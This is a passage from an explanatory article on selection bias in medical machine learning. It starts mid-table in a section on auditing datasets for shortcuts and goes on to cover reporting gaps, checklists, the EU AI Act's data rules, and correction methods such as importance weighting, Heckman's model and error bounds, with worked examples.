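|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe how the images were collected and give no information about the patient. Image height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. A model could still detect the original height and width after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. In a set of clinical notes labelled for stigmatising language, medical specialty was more strongly tied to the label than race or sex was in two of three tasks. Groups may still have been treated unequally, because a specialty can stand in for a group. For example, about 95 percent of the paediatric patients were Black.

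To judge how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the data, tied it to the outcome as strongly as a real attribute was, and trained a model. They then tested the model on cases where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. For some attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This test is close to a worst case because it assumes the shortcut is perfectly visible and its meaning reverses. Shortcuts in real data can still do substantial harm. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that raised 40 percent more false alarms on images where doctors had marked the skin.

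G-AUDIT can score only attributes that the dataset records. ISIC's files have no entry for rulers, so an auditor would have to label them first. The tool also can't distinguish a shortcut from a sign of disease, so a doctor has to decide which one a risky attribute is.

The tool's most serious limit for selection bias is that it measures associations only among the cases present. If a dataset contained no one with dark skin, skin colour would have no measurable association with the outcome, and the tool would give it a utility close to zero. The score of 0.000 in the table is therefore not evidence that a model will work on all skin colours. For the skin images, the researchers also dropped every case with a missing attribute, so the audit was a complete-case analysis.

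Different audit methods can disagree. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for medical images, compared 12 of them on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false positives, but it could also miss weak shortcuts, which only about five methods detected.

### How often studies leave out the basics

Most of these checks need information that many studies don't report. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* summarises a review by Navarro and colleagues of 152 studies of machine learning models for medical prediction. In 63 of them, the patients did not represent the target population or the study gave too little information to tell. The 89 studies mentioned earlier, which ignored censoring or gave no information about it, come from the same review. Both counts combine studies that made a mistake with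 studies that may only have failed to describe what they did, so they don't show how many models were biased.

Commercial products are no better documented. Walston and colleagues collected 545 published studies that tested 252 radiology products on sale in the United States or Europe. Of the studies, 392 broke the patients down by sex, age group or race, but only 77 gave both the size of the groups and the product's accuracy in each. Forty-five studies reported race or ethnicity, and 8 of those reported accuracy by race. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were not clearly better or worse at reporting results by group.

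These figures describe the patients in the tests, but information about training data is also scarce. Mirugwe cites a review in which fewer than 30 percent of authorised medical AI devices disclosed the demographic make-up of their training data. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that 3.6 percent of regulatory files for devices on the FDA's list disclosed race and ethnicity.

### Guidelines and the EU's rule on representative data

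Researchers have written several checklists that cover selection. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI list what authors should report, while PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge a finished study. STANDING Together and datasheets for datasets concern the data itself.

| Document | Who uses it | What it covers about selection |
|---|---|---|
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Reviewers of prediction models | Whether the data sources and the rules for including people were appropriate |
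| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Authors of prediction studies | Where the data came from, how representative they are, who was eligible, how many people remained at each stage, and how the authors handled missing values |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Authors of studies of diagnostic tests | How the authors found participants, a flow count, how severe the disease was, and what other illnesses the people without it had |
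| STANDING Together (2024) | Makers and users of health datasets | Who is in the data, who is missing and why, and whether the data suit the intended use |
| Datasheets for datasets (2018) | Makers of any dataset | Whether the data are a sample of something larger, how the makers checked that the sample was representative, and what they removed in cleaning |

Authors can comply with a reporting checklist by stating that their sample is unrepresentative. That disclosure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the model, but it doesn't improve the model.

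Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Their training and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must suit the people and place the system is meant for. Developers must look for biases and gaps in the data. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to do so, which removes one common reason for not recording it. The article sets no numerical threshold, so developers have to argue that their datasets are representative enough.

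The Act originally applied this article from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Which dates apply depends on whether the postponement has become law, which developers can check in the Act's current text.

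### Do the rules change practice?

The best evidence comes from STARD, an older checklist whose first version, published in 2003, listed 25 items that a study of a diagnostic test should report. In 2014, Daniël Korevaar and colleagues pooled six comparisons of studies from before and after STARD's publication and found that the later studies reported about 1.4 more items on average. Some of that small gain may have come from a general improvement in reporting.

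Reporting has improved little in recent years. Walston and colleagues found that the odds of a study describing its patients' demographics rose by about 6.5 percent with each year of publication, but they found no clear rise in the share that reported accuracy by group. They searched for studies in November 2024, too early to see any effect of TRIPOD+AI or the checklists that followed it. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found little improvement from 2020 to 2023. Over those years, 58.6 percent of the studies gave patients' sex or gender and 35.8 percent gave their race, ethnicity or ancestry.

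Regulators have so far asked for little of this evidence. Walston and colleagues point out that approval in the United States or Europe shows that a product works for its intended use, but not that it works equally well for every group. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared in the United States to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and the studies often left out vulnerable groups.

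As US federal requirements narrow, buyers themselves could ask vendors for the missing figures. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders a pre-purchase checklist and sample clauses for vendor contracts.

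## Correcting a biased sample and bounding the error that remains

A developer who finds selection bias doesn't always have to start again. They can give more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, have the system withhold predictions for people unlike those in its data, or calculate a bound on how large the error might be. All of these methods require assumptions about why cases entered the dataset, and none can supply kinds of case that are missing from it entirely.

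### Importance weights

An importance weight makes a sampled case count for more or less, so that each kind of case has the influence it would have in the target population. The formula comes from rearranging the selection equation. If selection depends only on the inputs x, then

P(x, y) = P(x, y | s = 1) × P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x)

The weight for a case with inputs x is therefore

w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x)

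which is the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for that kind of case. If the outcome also affects selection, the denominator becomes P(s = 1 | x, y), and the developer needs outside information about outcomes as well as inputs.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average memory test score of a town's 100,000 adults. Students make up 5 percent of the adults but 90 percent of the 1,000 people in the sample.

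| | Students | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the town | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| People in the sample | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 18% | 0.105% |
| Weight | 0.056 | 9.5 |
| Average score | 80 | 60 |

The overall chance of selection is 1 percent, so a student's weight is 0.01/0.18 = 0.056. Weighting lowers the average score from 78 to 61, which is correct for the town if the sampled students and non-students are typical of their groups.

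The weighted average depends almost entirely on the 100 non-students, so it is much less precise than an average from 1,000 random adults. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, measure this loss with the effective sample size. When the weights average 1, it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of the weights)

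The variance here is 8.03, so the effective sample size is 1,000/9.03, or about 111, and the margin of error is three times as wide as it would be for a random sample of 1,000 people. Adding 9,000 more students would leave the effective sample size at 111, but adding 100 more non-students would raise it to 221.

If the sample had no non-students, their chance of selection would be zero and no weight would exist for them. Software could still give each of the 1,000 students a weight of 1 and report an average of 80.

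A few very large weights can make results unstable. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise in which the analyst raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, students would count for 41 percent of the weighted sample. The effective sample size would rise to 271, but the estimated average would be 68, which is 7 points too high.

To train a model with importance weights, a developer multiplies the error on each case by that case's weight. In the example, an error on a non-student would count 171 times as much as the same error on a student. Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit the true relation, like the straight line fitted to a curve earlier. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds that ignoring a relevant difference between sample and population biases a model, but that weighting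 for an irrelevant difference also increases its error. If memory scores were unrelated to being a student, the weights would triple the margin of error without correcting any bias.

### Where the weights come from

The researcher in the example knew how many students live in the town. Developers usually have to estimate the chance of selection, and doing so requires outside data, as Kundu and colleagues explain.

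Post-stratification uses population totals, usually from a census. The analyst groups people into cells, such as women aged 40 to 49 with a degree, and weights each person by their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The town example is post-stratification with two cells. With many cells, some will contain nobody, or only one or two people with very large weights.

Raking needs only the population totals for each variable separately. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then for age, and repeats until both match. It can't fix a gap in a combination of variables, such as the missing older women in an earlier example. In that example, the sample's totals for sex and age already matched the population's, so raking would leave every weight at 1.

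Other methods choose weights that make the sample's weighted averages, such as mean age and mean income, equal the population's. Matching means alone can leave the sample unrepresentative. If half of a population is 30 years old and half is 70, a sample of 50-year-olds has the right mean age without any weighting. Entropy balancing can also match variances, and kernel mean matching compares the averages of many functions of the inputs.

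A developer who has individual records from the target population can train a classifier to tell them from the sample, as in the audits described earlier. The weight is then

w(x) = [P(target | x) / P(sample | x)] × (number of sample records / number of target records)

Suppose there are 2,000 sample records and 1,000 target records, and the classifier gives a person a 60 percent probability of coming from the target records. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by the ratio of sample records to target records gives a weight of 1.5 × 2 = 3. The classifier's probabilities must be accurate because an error in a very small probability can change a weight severalfold.

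### Why weights can have little effect on a flexible model

A weight changes how much each mistake adds to the training error. A straight line has to miss some points, so weights pull it towards the points with the largest weights. A large neural network can often classify every training case correctly, which leaves no mistakes to weight.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 small photographs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

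On a typical test photograph, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label. Among networks with the same weights but different random starting values, 78 percent agreed. (The first figure is for majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks.)

The explanation comes from earlier work on simpler networks. Once a network classifies every case correctly, it can reduce its training error further by becoming more confident. As it does, the boundary between the classes moves towards the position that leaves the widest gap on either side. That position depends on where the nearest cases are, and weighting the cases differently doesn't change it.

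Byrd and Lipton restored some of the weights' effect by penalising large parameters, a technique called L2 regularisation. But the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, and they knew of no principled way to choose that strength.

Stopping early also preserves some of the benefit of re-weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, training ends at the same point with or without weights.

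Both studies weighted classes instead of kinds of input, but in either case a network that makes no training errors can't reduce errors on some training examples by accepting more on others. Such a network needs no correction if it also predicts well for every kind of case. But if it has only memorised the few non-students in its training data, larger weights won't add information about how other non-students differ, and the developer needs data on more non-students.

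Weights remain useful for testing. If a model is wrong about 4 percent of students and 20 percent of non-students, its error rate is 5.6 percent on the original sample and 19.2 percent after weighting. The weighted rate is the correct one for the town.

### The UK Biobank

Researchers have used the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 volunteers, in thousands of papers. Between 2006 and 2010, the study invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5 percent took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with 687,491 people of eligible ages and areas in the 2011 census, which had a 95 percent response rate.

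| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| Women | 50.8% | 54.6% | 51.2% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |

The volunteers were less than half as likely to report poor health, although they were 3.5 years older on average. To calculate weights, van Alten and colleagues predicted who took part from ten characteristics that both sources recorded, including region, education, housing and health. Allowing for combinations of these characteristics gave 4,820 possible predictors, and an automatic procedure chose among them.

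All 21 associations tested between pairs of characteristics differed between the Biobank volunteers and the census. In the census, people in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely to have a job than other people, but among the volunteers the gap was 30 points. Some associations changed direction. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely in the Biobank. Older people in poor health were probably especially unlikely to volunteer.

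Weighting removed 87 percent of the bias on average in associations between yes-or-no characteristics, and 78 percent in other associations. These figures favour the method because the weights were built from the same characteristics. In a harder test, van Alten and colleagues recalculated the weights without the two characteristics in each association, and weighting then removed about 69 percent of the bias. Weighting will probably perform more like this for characteristics the census did not cover, and it could do worse if personality or other unrecorded traits affect who volunteers.

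The correction greatly reduced precision. On average across several analyses, the 491,268 volunteers gave as much information as a representative sample of 156,698 people, or 32 percent of the original number, so margins of error were about 1.8 times as wide.

Some epidemiologists doubt that volunteer bias matters much for associations. Earlier studies compared the Biobank with national health surveys and found that it had little effect on how risk factors such as smoking relate to death. Van Alten and colleagues object that those surveys had response rates averaging 68 percent and far fewer people to compare. But their own weights also changed most associations with death only slightly. The exception was exercise. Compared with people who exercised more than 7.5 hours a week, those who did none had a 34 percent higher death rate before weighting and a 103 percent higher rate after it. This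 shows that the result is sensitive to weighting, but not that the weighted figure is right, because nobody knows the true figure for the population.

Weighting can also change genetic results. Schoeler and colleagues weighted the Biobank to match a health survey and re-examined 1,690 links between genetic variants and 19 traits. The estimated effect shrank by at least a fifth for 25 percent of the links and grew by at least a fifth for 17 percent. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, which used weights based on the census, found that effects mostly grew. The direction of the correction can therefore depend on the choice of reference data.

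Selection can weaken real effects in a sample, so weighting can make them easier to detect even when it reduces the effective sample size. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* found that weighting a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, increased the statistical power of genetic analyses despite this reduction.

### Heckman's correction for unrecorded causes

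Weights can correct only for recorded causes of selection. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* warns that when the main causes are unrecorded, weighting still changes the estimates and can give a false impression that the bias is gone. James Heckman's method is meant to correct for unrecorded causes by modelling selection and the outcome together.

The first equation predicts selection from the inputs x and at least one further variable z:

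P(s = 1 | x, z) = Φ(δx + γz)

Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. The second equation describes the outcome among selected cases:

average of y = βx + ρσλ

Here β is the effect the researcher wants to estimate, σ is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that x doesn't explain, and ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on selection and on the outcome. The last term, λ, is the inverse Mills ratio, which measures how unusual the unrecorded influences on a person's selection must be, on average, for that person to have been selected.

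Suppose enthusiasm for mental exercise makes people more likely to join a memory study and better at its test. People with a 90 percent chance of joining need little enthusiasm to join, so their λ is 0.2. People with a 10 percent chance who join anyway are probably very enthusiastic, and their λ is 1.75. If ρ is 0.5 and σ is 10 points, the study overstates scores by 1 point for people with a 90 percent chance of joining and by 8.8 points for people with a 10 percent chance. Heckman's method estimates these errors and removes them.

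To do this reliably, the method needs a variable z that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. In a study of memory, researchers could create one by randomly offering some people £5 to take part and others £50. The payment can't improve anyone's memory, so if the participants offered £5 score higher than those offered £50, the difference must come from who agreed to join. This is the reverse of the shadow variable that lenders look for, which must predict the outcome without affecting selection.

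Without such a variable, λ depends only on x. Because λ is nearly linear over much of its range, the method can barely separate its effect from the ordinary effect of x, and the estimates become unstable. The standard version also assumes a linear relation for the outcome and normally distributed unrecorded influences.

*Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* describes how Mignogna and colleagues tested a correction for selection bias on UK Biobank members who took a reasoning test at a later follow-up. Before the correction, 11 regions of the genome were significantly linked to the scores. Afterwards, only 3 were, and the estimated effects were 15 percent smaller on average. The true effects are unknown, so the results don't show how many of the other 8 links were false.

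### When the data determine the answer

Before choosing a correction method, a researcher can check whether any method could work. Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed how to do this in 2014 for researchers who can draw a causal diagram of how cases enter the data. The selected data alone are enough to recover P(y | x) only if selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same inputs.

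They also proved that outside data can sometimes fill the gap. Suppose the connection between selection and outcome runs entirely through a third variable c. If the study records c, and another source gives its distribution in the population at each value of x, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, s = 1) × P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the values of c. Say health-conscious people are likelier to join a heart study. Among its 60-year-olds, 80 percent are health-conscious, with a 2 percent risk of a heart attack, and the rest have a 10 percent risk. The study's average is 3.6 percent. If a national survey finds that only 40 percent of 60-year-olds are health-conscious, the correct risk is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 percent. The survey doesn't need to record a single heart attack.

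The theorems assume that the diagram is correct. Suppose health-conscious people differ from others in the study's area, but heart patients also refuse to join because they are tired of hospitals. Then the diagram is missing an arrow, and the figure of 6.8 percent will be wrong.

### Training for the worst plausible mix

A developer may not know the target population's exact mix but may know the range it falls in. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise its error on the mix in that range that gives the highest error.

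Suppose non-students make up 10 percent of a sample and somewhere between 20 and 80 percent of the target population. The developer can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on students | 5% | 12% |
| Error on non-students | 30% | 15% |
| Error in the sample | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Error if 20% are non-students | 10% | 12.6% |
| Error if 80% are non-students | 25% | 14.4% |

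Ordinary training would favour model A, which has the lower error in the sample, while training for the worst mix would favour model B, whose error never exceeds 14.4 percent. If non-students made up less than 32 percent of the population, model A would have been the better choice. A developer who sets the range of mixes too wide therefore gives up accuracy to guard against mixes that don't occur.

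The possible mixes are all reweighted versions of the observed data, so this method can't prepare a model for a group missing from that data. It also has the same problem as importance weights in large networks. A network that makes no training errors has zero training error even under the worst mix, so the developer again has to stop training early or penalise large parameters.

### Predicting only for people like those studied

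In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Vinod Kumar Chauhan and colleagues argue that a model should not make predictions for people unlike those in its training data. Their system, T-Net, trains one neural network on both selected and excluded patients to recognise who would have been selected, and another on selected patients to predict the outcome. T-Net makes a prediction only if the first network accepts the patient, and refers everyone else to a doctor. A variant, MT-Net, does both tasks in one network with shared layers, which helps when data are scarce.

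Chauhan and colleagues tested these systems on synthetic data and on two real datasets, about diabetes and COVID-19, from which they artificially removed patients' outcomes. On the real datasets, T-Net's average AUROC stayed within 0.005 of the AUROC of a model tested only on patients like those selected. Several correction methods did worse than no correction, as kernel mean matching and imputation of the missing outcomes did on the COVID-19 data.

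The comparison favors T-Net because the researchers scored it only on patients it accepted, but scored most of the other methods on all patients. T-Net uses the same prediction network as the uncorrected model. Suppose that network is right for 90 percent of 800 patients who resemble the training data and 60 percent of 200 who don't. Its accuracy across all 1,000 patients is 84 percent. If T-Net accepts exactly the 800 who resemble the training data, its accuracy will be 90 percent, although no prediction has improved.

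The synthetic data were also a poor test of correction methods. The rule that generated them made selection almost completely predictable from a patient's inputs, so many kinds of patient had practically no chance of selection. Weighting can't work without overlap, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of being selected. Three correction methods did little better than guessing for the excluded patients.

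Withholding predictions is still sensible when a doctor is available and the alternative is a guess. It only works if the hospital recorded the inputs of excluded patients and those inputs explain who was excluded. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the people referred to doctors may be mostly from marginalised groups, who would then benefit least from the software. They also recommend always training an uncorrected model for comparison, because selection sometimes does no harm.

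### Bounding an association

When researchers can't correct a result for selection bias, they may still be able to calculate the most that the bias could have changed it. Smith and VanderWeele derived such a bound for risk ratios and applied it to a Brazilian study of the Zika virus. That study found that the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73.1 times as high for babies exposed to Zika in the womb as for unexposed babies. It included live births and stillbirths but not pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion.

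Suppose access to medical care can change the risk of microcephaly by a factor of 2, and that its relation to whether a pregnancy continued has a strength of at most 1.7 among infected women and 1.5 among uninfected women. The largest possible bias is then

(2 × 1.7) / (2 + 1.7 − 1) × (2 × 1.5) / (2 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.51

The true ratio would be at least 73.1/1.51, or 48.4. For selection to explain the whole association, the four factors would have to be far stronger, at least 16.6 each if they were all equal. The inputs to the formula are assumptions, but a sceptical reader can replace them and check whether the conclusion still holds.

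### Bounding a model's error

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derived a limit for a finished model's error in the target population. They assume that the developer knows some causes of selection, called a here, and has population data on how those causes occur together. Other causes, b, appear in the sample, but the developer has only their means and variances for the population. The bound is

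error in the target population ≤ average over selected cases of (w × φ × loss)

w = P(a) / P(a | s = 1)

φ = max over b of P(x, y | a, b, s = 1) / P(x, y | a, s = 1)

The loss is the penalty for the model's error on a case. The weight w is the usual correction for the known causes. The factor φ accounts for the other causes, and is calculated by assuming, for each combination of inputs and outcome, the value of b that makes that combination most common.

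Suppose b indicates whether a person is disabled, and the sample already matches the population on a, so w is 1. The model makes two kinds of mistake.

| | Not disabled | Disabled | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of mistake | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Second kind of mistake | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| All mistakes | 10% | 30% | 33% |

If 10 percent of the sample is disabled, the model's error rate in the sample is 12 percent. The true rate must be between 10 and 30 percent, whatever share of the population is disabled. The bound is 33 percent, the sum of the larger shares. The bound is higher than either group's error rate because it uses the worst value of b separately for each kind of mistake.

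The bound holds under three assumptions: among people with the same values of a and b, selection is unrelated to inputs and outcome; the sample overlaps with the whole target population; and the loss is never negative. A developer also has to work out which variables belong in b. Liu and colleagues fit a selection model that makes the sample's weighted means and variances match the population's, then keep the variables that clearly contribute to the model.

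They tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, the American research programme. They simulated selection and hid most of the data on the full group. They measured error in log loss. A model that always predicts a 50 percent risk has a log loss of 0.69. The estimated bound was at or above the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97 percent of tests. It was 0.06 too high on average and at most 0.17 too high in 95 percent of tests.

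The best alternative, ordinary weighting on the known causes, gave an estimate at or above the true error in 82 percent of tests. This comparison favours the bound because the alternatives are designed to estimate the error, and a good estimate should often fall slightly below the true value. Liu and colleagues searched for prediction tasks in which selection did substantial harm, so the tests don't measure how often it does.

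A test with real selection used MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at one American hospital, as the biased sample and All of Us as the target. For models predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the true increase in error, which the other methods underestimated. For deaths in hospital, the method also predicted an increase, but All of Us lacks some of the data needed to check it.

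All of Us does not perfectly represent the American population. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* notes that the cohort's participants are volunteers, who may differ from other Americans in their health and risk factors. The MIMIC-IV results therefore show that the bound can predict errors in a broader group of patients, but not necessarily in the whole country.

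The estimated bound can also be too low. With a small sample or very strong selection, some kinds of patient are missing from the data, so the calculation leaves out the model's errors on them. Liu and colleagues provide checks for this problem, such as whether the weights vary greatly. They developed the method mainly for data with a limited number of categories and tested it on fairly simple models, so it may not work as well for images or language models.

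### Collecting new data

Only new data can make up for a group missing from the sample, and collecting more data can also be a cheap way to gain precision. In the town example, adding 100 non-students would improve the estimate more than adding any number of students. Van Alten and colleagues suggest that future biobanks could telephone people instead of writing to them, pay participants, and concentrate on those least likely to reply. They also recommend asking some questions in the same words as the national census, so researchers can calculate weights later.

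A small random sample can help correct a large biased one. Suppose a biobank has 50,000 volunteers from a region of 1 million adults, including 4,000 smokers. A random survey of 1,000 adults in the region finds 200 smokers, so the region has about 200,000 smokers and 800,000 non-smokers. The chance of joining the biobank was about 2 percent for smokers and 5.75 percent for non-smokers, which gives weights of 2.5 and 0.87. Kundu and colleagues describe methods that do this with many characteristics at once. The survey needs to record a disease only if having the disease affects who joins.

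If the survey does record outcomes, the developer can also use it to find errors that weighting missed. Suppose a model trained on the biobank predicts an average risk of 10 percent for 400 randomly chosen people, and 15 percent of them develop the disease. The predictions are about 5 points too low on average, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. As with randomly approved loans, the developer can correct the average without knowing the reasons for selection, but still needs the larger dataset for details such as the risk at a particular combination of age, sex and smoking. The sample will no longer be random if many of the people chosen refuse to take part.

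The best use of a limited budget depends on how much the developer trusts the existing data. If the researcher in the town can afford to test 500 more people, adding 500 randomly chosen non-students to the original 1,000 people would give an effective sample size of 664. Discarding the original sample and testing 500 random adults would give an effective sample size of only 500, but the result would not depend on whether the 900 students and 100 non-students who volunteered were typical of their groups.
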